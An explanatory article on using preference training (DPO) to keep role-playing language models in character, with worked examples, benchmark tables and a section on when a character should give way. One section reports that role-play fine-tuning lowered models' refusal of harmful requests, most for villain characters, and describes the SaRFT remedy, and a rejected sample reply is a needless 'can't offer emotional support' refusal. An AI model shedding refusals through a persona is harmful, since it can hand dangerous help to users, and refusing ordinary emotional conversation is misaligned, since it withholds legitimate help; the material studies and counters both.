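# Preference training for persona consistency in language model role-play

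## What persona consistency means and how preference training works

A role-playing model is a language model prompted or trained to speak and act as a particular character. People talk to such models for entertainment, and researchers use them as stand-ins for patients, students and participants in behavioural studies. Persona consistency is the extent to which the model stays in character. Preference training is one way to improve it. The trainer takes two replies to the same context, marks one as better, and adjusts the model to make that reply more likely relative to the other.

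Suppose a model plays Amos Tull, a butcher in Leeds in 1911 who is short-tempered, barely schooled and on bad terms with his brother-in-law Harold. A user asks what to do with a tough piece of brisket, and the model answers, "Stew it four hours. And don't tell Harold I gave you the good end." A few messages later the user mentions a quarrel with her sister, and the model replies, "I'm so sorry you're going through this! Here are five strategies for resolving family conflict." The second reply doesn't contradict any fact about Tull, but it no longer sounds like him and could have come from any chatbot.

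The *persona* here is Tull: his voice, knowledge, values, feelings and relationships. The *profile* is the written description of him that the model receives, usually in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. A profile typically covers identity and appearance, personality, abilities, way of speaking, social background, personal history and ties to the other people in the scene, according to the schema in *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026). *OSPD* (2026), which presents a training method for persona-consistent dialogue, uses full profiles of about 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and brief ones of about 100. Even a full profile leaves out most of a person. Tull's might not mention sisters, but the model still has to produce something he would say about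 them. A reply is *in character* if it fits the persona in the present context and *out of character* otherwise.

When chat models break character, they tend to slip back into the assistant persona because of how developers train them. A pre-trained model can continue text in almost anyone's voice, but later training mainly teaches it to play a helpful AI assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe this assistant as the models' default identity in *The Assistant Axis*. When they assigned models roles close to the assistant's own, such as lawyer or debugger, the models typically took on the job but still introduced themselves as language models. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) add in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* that training on human feedback often makes models cheerful, which makes it harder for them to play someone depressed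 or disagreeable.

Researchers also grade how far out of character a reply is. Lu and colleagues had a judge model (a language model prompted to score replies) sort answers into full role-play, no role-play, and a middle class in which the model still calls itself an AI but shows some traits of the role. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses a four-point scale, from 0 for a model that identifies as an AI and refuses the question to 3 for one that fully plays the role. A character who declines to answer while staying in character also scores 3, so a reply can get full marks without answering the question. Tull's five strategies for family conflict are hard to place on this scale, since the model never says what it is. The rubric in *AdaMARP* (2026), a framework for role-play with several agents, comes closer to covering this case. It treats drift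 into "generic assistant-like language" as a failure of style, and its guiding question is whether a reader could still recognise the character with the names removed.

### Three separate demands

Persona consistency has three requirements, and a model can meet one while failing another. Each reply has to fit the profile. Replies also must not contradict what the character said earlier, including details the model made up. If Tull has told the user that he has no children, he cannot send his son to the door ten minutes later, even if the profile doesn't mention children. Finally, the character has to be the same at turn 50 as at turn 1.

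Abdulhai and colleagues built a measure close to each demand. Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that a judge model finds compatible with the profile. Line-to-line consistency compares each line with all the earlier ones, and a line fails if it conflicts with any of them. For Q&A consistency, a language model answers a set of questions about the character after each turn, based on the conversation so far, and the judge compares these answers with ones drawn from the profile. A simulated patient described in the profile as avoiding crowds would fail this last measure if they came to like the idea of large parties halfway through, even if no single line was a flat contradiction.

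A model can score well on one measure and much worse on another. In open-ended conversations of 10 to 60 turns, Llama-8B-Instruct scored 0.99 out of 1 on line-to-line consistency and only 0.62 on fit to the profile. This means its lines almost never contradicted each other but often didn't match the person described.

The demand about turn 50 is the hardest to check with an average score. If 45 of 50 lines fit the profile, the score is 0.9 whether the five misses are scattered or all come at the end, but only a cluster at the end suggests persona drift, the loss of fit as a conversation goes on. (Lu and colleagues use "persona drift" to mean movement away from the assistant, which is desirable when a model plays Tull.) A consistent character can still change. For example, Tull can make peace with Harold if the conversation gives him a reason. Abdulhai and colleagues concede that their measures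 may penalize justified shifts in tone or opinion.

### What imitation leaves out

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example replies. Write x for the context, meaning the profile and the conversation so far, y for a reply, and π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to that reply in that context. A model writes one token at a time, so π(y | x) is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply. The product is tiny, and people therefore work with its logarithm, the log-probability. The SFT loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

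L = −log π(y | x)

averaged over the examples. It falls as the example replies become more probable.

This loss includes only replies worth copying, so the assistant's five strategies for family conflict don't appear in it. Because the probabilities of all possible replies sum to one, making Tull's proper answer more likely must make some other replies less likely, but the loss doesn't specifically lower the probability of the assistant's answer. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, showed that the probability of unwanted replies can rise instead. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the preferred replies in a public dataset of human preferences. The log-probabilities of the dispreferred replies rose along with those of the preferred ones, and were sometimes higher, even though the model never trained on the dispreferred replies. The dataset was about helpfulness and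 harmlessness, so the experiment shows the mechanism but doesn't measure the size of the effect in role-play.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how single training examples change a model's other predictions, explains that early in SFT, each update raises the probability of a wide range of replies that resemble the example, regardless of finer differences in quality. This is a problem for Tull because a reply can share nine-tenths of its words with a good one and still break character by ending with "I hope this helps."

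### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair adds the missing comparison. It consists of a context x and two replies to it, the chosen y⁺ and the rejected y⁻. For Tull, y⁺ might be "Take her a pie and say nowt till she's eaten it", and y⁻ might be the five strategies.

Learning from pairs requires some link between the quality of replies and the choices that people make between them. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each reply has a hidden score r(x, y), and that a judge prefers y⁺ to y⁻ with probability

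p(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x) = exp r(x, y⁺) / (exp r(x, y⁺) + exp r(x, y⁻)) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The sign ≻ means "wins against", and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

Earlier methods trained a separate reward model to estimate r and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring replies, with a penalty for straying from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate model. They began from a known solution to the penalised problem: the best model takes the starting model's probability for each reply, multiplies it by exp(r(x, y) / β), and rescales so that the total is one. Solving this for the score gives

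r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Here π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, usually the one that SFT produced. The positive number β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model to the reference. Z(x) is the rescaling factor, and computing it would mean summing over every possible reply. It depends only on the context, however, and the two replies in a pair share their context, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), given here for one pair:

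L = −log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))

Δ⁺ = log π(y⁺ | x) − log π₀(y⁺ | x)

Δ⁻ = log π(y⁻ | x) − log π₀(y⁻ | x)

Δ⁺ is the change in the chosen reply's log-probability since preference training began, and Δ⁻ is the corresponding change for the rejected reply. The scaled margin is β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻).

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) uses β = 0.1 to train personas into small open models. Suppose that, with this value, some training has raised the log-probability of Tull's advice about the pie by 2 relative to the reference model and lowered that of the five strategies by 3. Then Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ = 2 − (−3) = 5, and the scaled margin is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The implied preference is σ(0.5) ≈ 0.6225, so the model's own probabilities imply a 62% chance that the pie advice is preferred. The loss is −log 0.6225 ≈ 0.47, using natural logarithms. Before the first update, both changes were zero, which gives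 a preference of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

Raising a reply's log-probability by 2 makes it about 7.4 times as likely, and lowering it by 3 makes it about a twentieth as likely. Both changes are small compared with a whole reply's total log-probability. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a run with GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs in which whole replies had an average log-probability of about −247 (chosen) and −259 (rejected) at the first epoch (pass through the data).

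Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen reply up and that of the rejected reply down, with a strength proportional to β(1 − σ(margin)). The factor 1 − σ(margin) is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.38 in the example, so pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order count for more than pairs it already separates well. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference before the push weakens. With β = 0.5, the changes in the example would give a scaled margin of 2.5 and reduce the push to 15% of its starting strength, compared with 76% for β = 0.1.

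DPO uses rejected replies, which SFT lacks, but Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen replies matters more. Performance hardly changed when they held the chosen replies fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, but it rose consistently when they improved the chosen replies. The model that minimises the DPO loss reweights the reference model by a ratio raised to the power 1/β. The ratio is how common a reply is among the chosen ones divided by how common it is among the rejected ones. Their analysis suggests that where chosen replies hardly ever occur, the exact make-up of the rejected set therefore makes little difference. Pan and colleagues did not study role-play, but extrapolating from their analysis, a rejected reply in which Tull discusses cryptocurrency would teach the model very little, while one that is almost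 right would teach it more. The ratio reflects any difference between chosen and rejected replies, not just differences in character, so if the chosen replies happen to be shorter, the model learns to be brief.

### From labelled contradictions to automatic pairs

Language models were trained to avoid inconsistent lines before DPO existed. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) used dialogue data with labelled contradictions to train models to give contradictory lines a lower probability. In *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Shea and Yu (2023) objected that this method punishes individual tokens, which can make replies incoherent, and doesn't reward lines that express the persona. They instead used offline reinforcement learning, which rewards and punishes whole lines from a fixed set of existing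 dialogue, so the model generates no new dialogue during training.

Shea and Yu took their training lines from PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between crowdworkers who played short personas ("i like to remodel homes"). A companion dataset, Dialogue NLI, has human-annotated labels for whether one PersonaChat sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Matching the two datasets gave about 42,000 candidate lines. Lines that followed from the persona got a reward of +1, and lines that contradicted it got −1. Shea and Yu used these to train the three-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had already fine-tuned on PersonaChat by imitation. Before the new training, the model's losses on consistent and contradictory lines differed only slightly, much as one would expect from the argument about SFT.

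On a test in which the model ranked 31 candidates for the next line, it put a contradictory one first 30.6% of the time before training and about 20% after. Shea and Yu tried two weightings. One, called GOLD, scales every example by how likely the current model finds it; their own, VaRMI, does so only for the contradictions and gives the consistent lines full weight. Thirty people then chatted with each version and rated it out of 5:

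| Version | Consistency with persona | Quality of conversation |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 3.67 | 3.20 |
| with GOLD | 4.30 | 2.77 |
| with VaRMI | 3.97 | 3.33 |

The most consistent bot was also the least enjoyable to talk to. Several users complained that it ignored what they had just said and talked about its persona instead. The chats were often only seven turns long, so they provide no evidence of how the bots would behave at turn 50.

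Shea and Yu considered the fixed supply of examples their biggest limitation, and later researchers mostly agreed. Labelling is harder for a rich character than for a one-line persona about remodelling homes. Ji, Lian and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Persona Consistency for LLMs' Role-Playing using Persona-Aware Contrastive Learning* that annotators must know a character deeply and still interpret it differently. This disagreement also fits poorly with the Bradley-Terry assumption of a single hidden score. Their method needs no annotators because the model writes both replies, the chosen one with access to the character's profile and the rejected one without it. *PersonaArena* (2026) uses data from simulated interactions to train Qwen3-8B, with 1,228 examples for SFT followed by 665 preference pairs for DPO. The DPO stage raised the model's score by 5.21% over SFT alone. The test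 scenarios were new to the model but came from the same simulator as the training data.

Such pairs can serve two different aims. Ji and colleagues want a model that takes any profile along with a conversation and changes its voice as soon as the profile changes. Maiya and colleagues want a model that keeps one persona without a profile in the prompt. In their method, a teacher model reads a description of the persona and writes the chosen replies, while the model in training writes the rejected ones without seeing the description. When a user asks for a different character, a model trained to be Tull should stay a butcher, whereas a profile-following model should drop Tull once it is given a new profile.

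## Deciding what counts as in character

Anyone who builds preference pairs has to decide which of two replies is better, and "more in character" is often too vague to settle it. Take a new character, Mara, with this profile:

> Mara is a retired harbour pilot who used to guide ships in and out of port. The year is 1950. She speaks in short, dry sentences. She will not lie to spare anyone's feelings. She grieves for her brother, lost at sea.

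A user plays a woman whose husband's trawler is two days overdue, and she asks Mara whether he will come home. One reply is "He will. Put the kettle on." Another is "I am unable to offer reassurance, as survival depends on a number of factors." The first sounds like Mara, but she can't know that it is true, and she doesn't tell comforting lies. The second is honest but too impersonal to sound like her. DPO can train on this pair with either reply labelled "chosen", so someone has to decide beforehand which fault is worse.

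### Five criteria

Most of what people mean by "in character" falls under five headings:

| Criterion | What it covers | Test question for Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Wording, rhythm, register and habits of speech | Could anyone else in the harbour have said this? |
| Knowledge and its limits | What the character knows, and what she cannot know | Could a pilot know this in 1950, and would a pilot get it wrong? |
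| Values and decisions | What she will and won't do, and her reasons | Does the choice follow from something she cares about? |
| Emotion | What she feels, how openly she shows it and what changes it | Do events so far account for this feeling? |
| Relationships | How she treats particular people, given their history | Would she say this to this person at this point? |

Voice is the easiest criterion to recognise and also the easiest to overdo. If a user asks Mara how to bring a freighter in through fog, "Slowly" is a good first answer, but by the third such reply she needs to say more. A full explanation takes several sentences, and she can give it without losing her dryness. A judge who looked only for low word counts would prefer the one-word caricature. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of free conversation with role-playing models, reserves its top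 mark for voice for replies with distinctive wording, rhythm and register.

A factually correct answer is out of character if it shows knowledge the character couldn't have. *CharacterBench* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user asking a character from seventeenth-century England about computers. The character fails if it knows all about them. Mara clearly shouldn't know about satellite navigation either, but radar is harder to judge. Ships carried it during the Second World War, so she would have heard of it, but her profile doesn't say whether she ever used it. If she distrusts it in one reply, that detail is plausible but invented, and later replies have to agree with it. A character can also know too little, as Mara would if she couldn't explain a tide table. The date also determines her history, since a Mara of 1930 with a living brother would need a different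 profile.

Her refusal to lie rules out "He will", but it doesn't oblige her to volunteer every grim thought. "I don't know. Wind's dropped. That helps him" fits the profile, and so might silence. "He's drowned. They always are" is harder to judge. It isn't a lie if she believes it, but it turns honesty into cruelty, which the profile never mentions. (Whether her honesty should give way when a real user is at risk is a separate question, about safety.)

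The only relationship the profile names is with Mara's dead brother, so her ties to everyone else have to come from the conversation. A stranger who asks about him in the second message should probably get a short answer, while someone who has talked with her all evening might hear the whole story. A user who claims a shared past, such as "I sailed with your brother," is harder to answer. Mara would probably ask which ship, since the profile doesn't rule out the claim and accepting it lets the scene develop.

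### Feelings that change for a reason

It is easy to mistake an unchanging mood for emotional consistency. If Mara grieves in the same flat tone in every reply, no line contradicts her profile, but she isn't responding to anything. Suppose the user brings her a letter that her brother wrote the week before he died. She might be angry that it took so long to arrive, or talk more than she has all evening. Either reaction is consistent if the letter explains it and the reaction still affects her afterwards. It is not consistent if she is back to dry remarks about the weather two messages later, as though she had never read the letter.

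Zhu and colleagues built both conditions into a rubric for whole conversations. A judge model reads the complete dialogue and gives marks from 1 to 5 on eleven dimensions, pointing to evidence for each. It leaves a dimension blank if the conversation was too short to show it. Three of the dimensions bear directly on Mara:

- *Persona stability* concerns identity, personality, values and role. A clear break within the character's first three turns earns a 1, and so does repeatedly abandoning the role. A mostly stable character who drifts noticeably late in the conversation gets a 3.
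- *Motivation consistency* concerns whether established motives can explain the character's important decisions and reactions. One or two abrupt decisions bring the mark down to 3.
- *Emotional development* gets a 1 if feelings reverse, escalate or vanish without an event to justify it, and a 3 if the overall course makes sense but is rushed or thinly supported. For a 5, changes have to be gradual, grounded in events and carried into later turns.

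Zhu and colleagues applied the rubric to 16 models. Each talked with simulators trained on the chat histories of five real users, and played ten characters. Four of the models show how far the dimensions can separate:

| Model | Persona stability | Motivation consistency | Emotional development | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.86 | 4.87 | 4.29 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.71 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 4.32 |
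| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.29 | 4.37 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| Grok 4.3 | 4.38 | 3.86 | 2.72 | 2.67 |

Grok 4.3 kept its persona about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did, but it scored more than a point lower on emotional development and only 1.71 on moving the plot forward. GPT-5.5 gave all these scores, and two other judges ranked the models' whole conversations rather differently (rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.53 with GPT-5.5). Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the gap of more than a point is harder to dismiss.

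### What a single reply can reveal

Most benchmarks score one reply at a time. Two common ones are CharacterEval, which Tu and colleagues published in 2024 with 77 characters from Chinese fiction, and CharacterBench, which has 3,956 characters, including celebrities and everyday people as well as fictional ones. Each comes with its own trained scoring model. They divide up the territory differently from each other and from the session rubric:

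| Criterion | CharacterEval | CharacterBench | Session rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Persona-utterance, persona-behaviour | Behaviour consistency | No separate dimension |
| Knowledge | Exposure, accuracy, hallucination | Fact accuracy, boundary consistency | Memory, cross-turn logic |
| Values and decisions | No separate metric | Attribute consistency, morality stability, morality robustness | Persona stability, motivation consistency |
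| Emotion | Empathy | Emotional self-regulation, empathetic responsiveness | Emotional development |
| Relationships | No separate metric | No separate dimension | Relationship development |

CharacterEval also covers fluency, coherence, contradiction, human-likeness, communication skills and variety of expression. CharacterBench adds memory of the conversation, human-likeness and engagement.

Some of the metrics have misleading names. Ji and colleagues explain that persona-behaviour in CharacterEval covers the actions, expressions and tones that the model describes in brackets, such as "(shrugs)". It has little to do with decisions. CharacterEval's empathy metric concerns the user's feelings, so the benchmark has no metric for the character's own. CharacterBench does have one, called emotional self-regulation, which measures the character's ability to identify and manage its own emotions.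 That would suit Mara, who keeps her grief under control, but a character whose profile gives him an ungovernable temper could lose marks for an accurate performance. Empathetic responsiveness includes soothing the user, which Mara does only when she can do so truthfully.

The two morality dimensions depart further from persona consistency. Morality stability measures whether the model keeps to positive morals after the user sends toxic messages. Morality robustness measures whether it does so even when its profile describes an immoral character, so the model scores high by not following part of its profile. A developer may well want that, but a trainer who counts the score as part of staying in character will teach the model to play immoral characters as moral ones.

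Zhou and colleagues call a dimension *dense* if every reply shows it and *sparse* if it appears only when the subject comes up. They class morality and believability (human-likeness and engagement) as dense and everything else as sparse. Mara's voice shows in every line, but her honesty shows only when a lie would be kinder, and her ignorance of satellites only when someone mentions them. To test a sparse dimension, Zhou and colleagues pick a detail from the profile or the conversation, write a question aimed at it, and give their judge model that detail along with the question. When they withheld the detail, the judge's correlation with human scores for memory fell from 0.80 to 0.32 on the Chinese test. The correlation for human-likeness, which has no target detail, fell only from 0.52 to 0.50.

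The same problem affects preference pairs. If Mara and the user are discussing the price of coal, both replies may fit her honesty and grief equally well, and the label will mostly reflect voice. A pair meant to teach honesty needs a context in which she has a reason to lie.

Tailored questions can't test every part of a character. CharacterBench conversations average about 11 turns, but only the last reply is scored, and the model under test usually didn't write the earlier ones. This can show whether Mara remembers the name of a ship from turn 3, but not whether the model would have let her anger over the letter build and fade at a believable pace, because someone else has already written that part. Motives and relationships are hard to test for the same reason. *CPO* (2025), which trains role-playing models by comparing replies, therefore supplements CharacterEval and CharacterBench with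 comparisons of whole 15-turn conversations.

Conversation also shows personality better than direct questions do. As one of its checks, CharacterEval has the character fill in a personality questionnaire. In *PsyPlay*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object that the answers depend on how the model understands the items and may not match how the character behaves with other people. They gave models personality traits, had them talk to each other, and asked GPT-3.5 to infer the traits from the dialogue. Human annotators agreed with GPT-3.5 in 499 of 567 cases (88%), but the figure was only 79% for extraversion. Longer conversations provided better evidence because the characters had more chances to show their personality, but they were also a harder test because the other speaker had more chances to lead the characters away from it.

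### When the criteria conflict

*CharacterGLM* (2023), which presents a Chinese role-playing model, rated consistency with the profile, human-likeness and engagement separately. Consistency and human-likeness can conflict. A Mara who starts every reply with "Aye" and compares everything to the tide would be easy to recognise but wouldn't sound like a real person. On CharacterBench, Claude 3 Opus had the highest persona score of 18 models (4.12 out of 5 in English) but scored only 3.23 for human-likeness. The older GPT-3.5-turbo scored lower for persona (3.92) but higher for human-likeness (3.69). A model can still do well on both, as Llama-3-70B did on the Chinese version, where it almost matched Claude on persona (4.09 against 4.10) and had the highest human-likeness score.

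An experiment by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in Character*, is better evidence than a comparison of different models, because it changed the behaviour of a single one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to write out its reasoning before replying in character. Then they forced it to reason for longer by replacing its signal to stop with words such as "wait". The CharacterBench scores moved in opposite directions:

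| Dimension | Normal reasoning | Forced longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of knowledge | 3.59 | 3.93 |
| Morality stability | 4.78 | 4.96 |
| Fit with profile's attributes | 4.14 | 2.58 |
| Fit with profile's behaviour | 3.91 | 2.61 |
| Human-likeness | 2.68 | 2.14 |

(The two rows on fit with the profile use the benchmark's automatically written questions.) Tang and colleagues blame two habits of reasoning models: they concentrate on the task and forget the role, and they think in a formal, structured style that spoils the character's own. A model playing Mara would be more careful not to show knowledge of satellites, but it would sound less like Mara. With longer reasoning, the average over all the dimensions fell from 3.57 to 3.05, which obscures the two improvements.

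Fidelity can also conflict with engagement, as it did for Shea and Yu's most consistent chatbot. Zhu and colleagues also found that users want different things. They derived a separate rubric from each of five volunteers' ratings. One volunteer liked characters who take the initiative and make concrete progress, while another liked awkward restraint and a slow warmth shown through actions. Mara would probably appeal to the second volunteer, but the first might lose interest in her.

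They then took pairs of replies from the same conversation that a volunteer had rated differently, and checked whether each rubric ranked them in the same order as the volunteer. The general quality rubric matched the volunteer's order 48% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The personal rubrics matched it 55% of the time, or 61% when the judge could also see the user's next message. Five people are a small sample, but the near-chance agreement suggests that "the user liked it" and "it was good role-play" shouldn't be treated as the same label. If a trainer collects pairs from user ratings, the model may learn to play Mara as someone who confides in strangers, because users enjoy it.

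A single overall score hides such conflicts. If the two replies to the trawlerman's wife are marked out of 5, "He will. Put the kettle on" might get 5 for voice and 1 for honesty, and the insurance company's reply 1 for voice and 5 for honesty. Both average 3, so a trainer who sees only the averages will discard the pair as a tie or pick a winner arbitrarily. With separate marks, the trainer can write a third reply that is both dry and honest, and pair it with each of the others. The third reply is the clear winner in both pairs, and teaches mainly honesty when paired with the first reply and mainly voice when paired with the second.

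### Fidelity to the profile or memory of the character

A good score for fidelity may also reflect what the model already knew. Benchmarks like famous characters because there is plenty of material about them, but the same material is in the training data. A model asked to play Harry Potter could ignore the profile and still do well. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, tested this by replacing the character's name in the prompt with a placeholder. They left other people's names in place, so the profile would still mention Ron and Hermione, and they restored the missing name in the replies before scoring. On CharacterEval, the average for the five character-consistency metrics changed as follows:

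| Model | With name | Without name |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 |
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 |

Only GPT-4o's fall was statistically significant, and Llama's average rose slightly. On a second benchmark, RoleAgentBench, a judge model compared the two versions directly and, for all three models, more often chose the reply written with the name. Peng and Chen conclude that earlier results may have benefited from models' memory of the characters. The direction of most results supports this conclusion, but the effect on CharacterEval is small.

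The small effect could mean that the model relies mostly on the profile, or that it can often tell who the character is without the name. Peng and Chen acknowledge that a model may still identify a character from nicknames, well-known traits or the people they talk to. In one of their examples, the nameless character answers Professor McGonagall's question about a flying lesson by insulting Potter and Longbottom. He is easy to recognize as Draco Malfoy. The experiment therefore measures how much the name adds to the other clues, which is probably less than memory contributes in total.

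More than half of GPT-4o's loss came from persona-behaviour, the metric for actions in brackets, which fell from 2.839 to 2.607. This metric also gained the most of the character consistency metrics when Peng and Chen gave the anonymous characters a personality type, which the model had worked out by answering a questionnaire in character. For GPT-4o it rose from 2.541 to 3.337 on a subset of 43 characters, while accuracy of knowledge fell slightly. In their sample replies, the anonymous Malfoy only talks until he is given a personality type, when he also scoffs and crosses his arms in brackets, which may partly explain the gain. Some of what the benchmark counts as fidelity may therefore be a habit of writing stage directions.

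Results for famous characters may also be a poor guide to how well models play unfamiliar ones. Zhou and colleagues had ten people talk to ten models for at least 20 turns per character and rate the models. They then compared the resulting ranking with those from two benchmarks, CharacterEval and CharacterBench. CharacterEval's ranking had a weak positive correlation with the human one for fictional characters (0.19) and a negative correlation for other kinds of character (−0.34). CharacterBench's correlations were higher, but they too were weaker for other kinds of character (0.53) than for fictional ones (0.83). Ten models are few for a rank correlation, and Zhou and colleagues were comparing their own benchmark, CharacterBench, with a rival.

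Invented characters such as Mara avoid much of this problem, and Zhu and colleagues wrote 240 of their 300 characters from scratch. A model can still play Mara as the gruff old sailor common in novels, and give her a pipe and a fondness for rum. Her profile neither includes nor rules out these details, but a judge model trained on the same novels may mark them as good characterisation.

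## Deciding when a character's values should give way

Suppose a trainer writes 2,000 preference pairs for Mara, a character grieving for her drowned brother, and the chosen reply in every pair is the more in-character one. The dataset never rewards leaving the role, so the model may keep playing Mara even when the user is in danger. But if the trainer adds several hundred pairs that reward dropping the role whenever someone mentions death, the model can no longer portray her grief.

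The trainer has to decide which contexts call for an exception and how far the chosen reply should depart from the role. The reply can stay fully in character, refuse in the character's voice, step outside the role for a sentence and return, or end the role-play.

### Characters with bad values

Stories need liars, bullies and murderers, so bad values alone are no reason to break a role. Yi, Jiang and colleagues found in *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) that models play such characters worse than virtuous ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted characters from an existing collection of scenes into four moral levels, and the researchers drew 200 from each level. They gave 18 model versions a profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor, without any extra training. Judge models then listed every inconsistency with the profile and rated its severity from 1 to 5. A character's score is 5,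 minus half the sum of these ratings, minus a tenth of the highest rating, plus 0.15 for each turn the character speaks.

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists, who put their own interests first | 2.71 |
| Villains, who set out to do harm | 2.62 |

Most of the drop in performance comes between the flawed characters and the selfish ones, so the models already had trouble with characters who were selfish but not malicious. They often replaced scheming with open aggression. In one scene, a manipulative fairy queen tries to charm her way into a suspicious king's tower. GLM-4.6 wrote a guarded battle of wits, while Claude Opus 4.1 had the two insult and shove each other.

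Yi and colleagues blame models' poor portrayal of villains on safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. Some of their results fit this explanation. Among villains, the traits with the largest penalties were hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52), and Claude Opus 4.1 ranked 16th of the 18 models at playing villains despite ranking near the top for general chat. Other results fit less well. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max played villains worse than any Claude model. Loyal characters drew penalties of 3.42 or more at every moral level, higher than the 3.33 for cruel villains, and safety training presumably doesn't discourage loyalty. Comparing the same model before and after safety training would be a better test. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

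Preference pairs could address this weakness. For example, a prompt might have Mara accuse a corrupt harbour-master of taking bribes. The chosen reply might be "Every crate's in the ledger, Mara. Come and count them," and the rejected one "Honesty matters to me, so I should admit that some crates are missing." The lie deceives only Mara, because the user knows that the man is a crook.

### How role-play training weakens refusals

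Training a model to play characters can also make it too compliant. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on each of 95 characters. The average role-play score, which measures word overlap with reference answers, rose from 19.62 to 27.32, but the share of harmful requests that the models refused fell from 98.46% to 74.78%.

The drop in refusals varied greatly with the character. The model trained as Queen Catherine still refused 94% of the requests, and the one trained as Stephen Hawking refused 88.9%. The model trained as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%, and the one trained as the horror-film killer Freddy Krueger refused 23.5%. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, but that alone wouldn't explain such a wide spread.

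Zhao and colleagues also propose a remedy, SaRFT, which looks for the training examples most likely to do damage. For each example reply y to a prompt x, it calculates two scores:

s_role = log π_role(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

s_unsafe = log π_unsafe(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

Here π₀ is the original model without a system prompt, π_role is the same model with the character's profile in the prompt, and π_unsafe is the model with the profile plus instructions to behave unsafely. SaRFT marks the example as risky if s_unsafe is the larger score. The model is still fine-tuned on all the examples, but on the risky ones an added penalty keeps its output close to the original model's.

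The table gives average refusal rates for ten characters on three sets of harmful requests:

| Model | Before training | After ordinary SFT | After SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

SaRFT recovered more than half of the loss in each model, with role-play scores about the same as after ordinary SFT. When the researchers applied the penalty to randomly chosen examples instead, Llama refused 82.9%, so about ten of the 14 points it regained came from the penalty and only four from choosing the right examples. However, the random version scored lower on role-play (25.64 against 26.91).

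These results are for SFT on models of up to nine billion parameters, and the loss under DPO could be larger or smaller. With preference pairs, however, the trainer can use the failure as the rejected reply. Suppose a user asks the poisoner in a murder mystery for a real recipe. The rejected reply supplies one, and the chosen reply is "A cook never shares her secrets. Drink up." The chosen reply keeps the poisoner wicked without teaching the user anything dangerous. The harbour-master's lie is also acceptable, because it causes harm only inside the story.

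### When the chosen reply leaves the character

Sometimes a refusal in the character's voice isn't enough. The clearest case is a user in danger. The table shows an exception pair for Mara next to an ordinary pair on a similar subject:

| | Exception pair | Ordinary pair |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The user has been playing the trawlerman's wife and writes, "Forget the story. This is me now, and I don't want to be alive tomorrow." | The user, still playing the wife, writes, "If he's gone, I don't know how I'll live in that house." |
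| Chosen | "I'm stopping the story. I'm an AI, not Mara, and I'm taking this seriously. Are you in danger right now? If so, please call emergency services. In the US you can also call or text 988. Is there someone who can be with you tonight?" | "One room at a time. I kept my brother's door shut a year." |
| Rejected | "Nights like this pass. I've sat through a few. Light the lamp and talk to me." | "I'm an AI and can't offer emotional support. Please contact a qualified professional." |

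The rejected reply in the exception pair is kind and sounds like Mara, so a judge who looked only at fit with the character would probably prefer it. The ordinary pair is meant to keep the model from learning to end the scene at every sad line. A message such as "I can't go on without him" falls between the two cases, because it could come from the wife or from the user. The model need only ask, "Stepping out of the story for a second: is that her talking, or you?" This interrupts the scene much less than a list of helplines would, and the model can decide how to continue from the answer.

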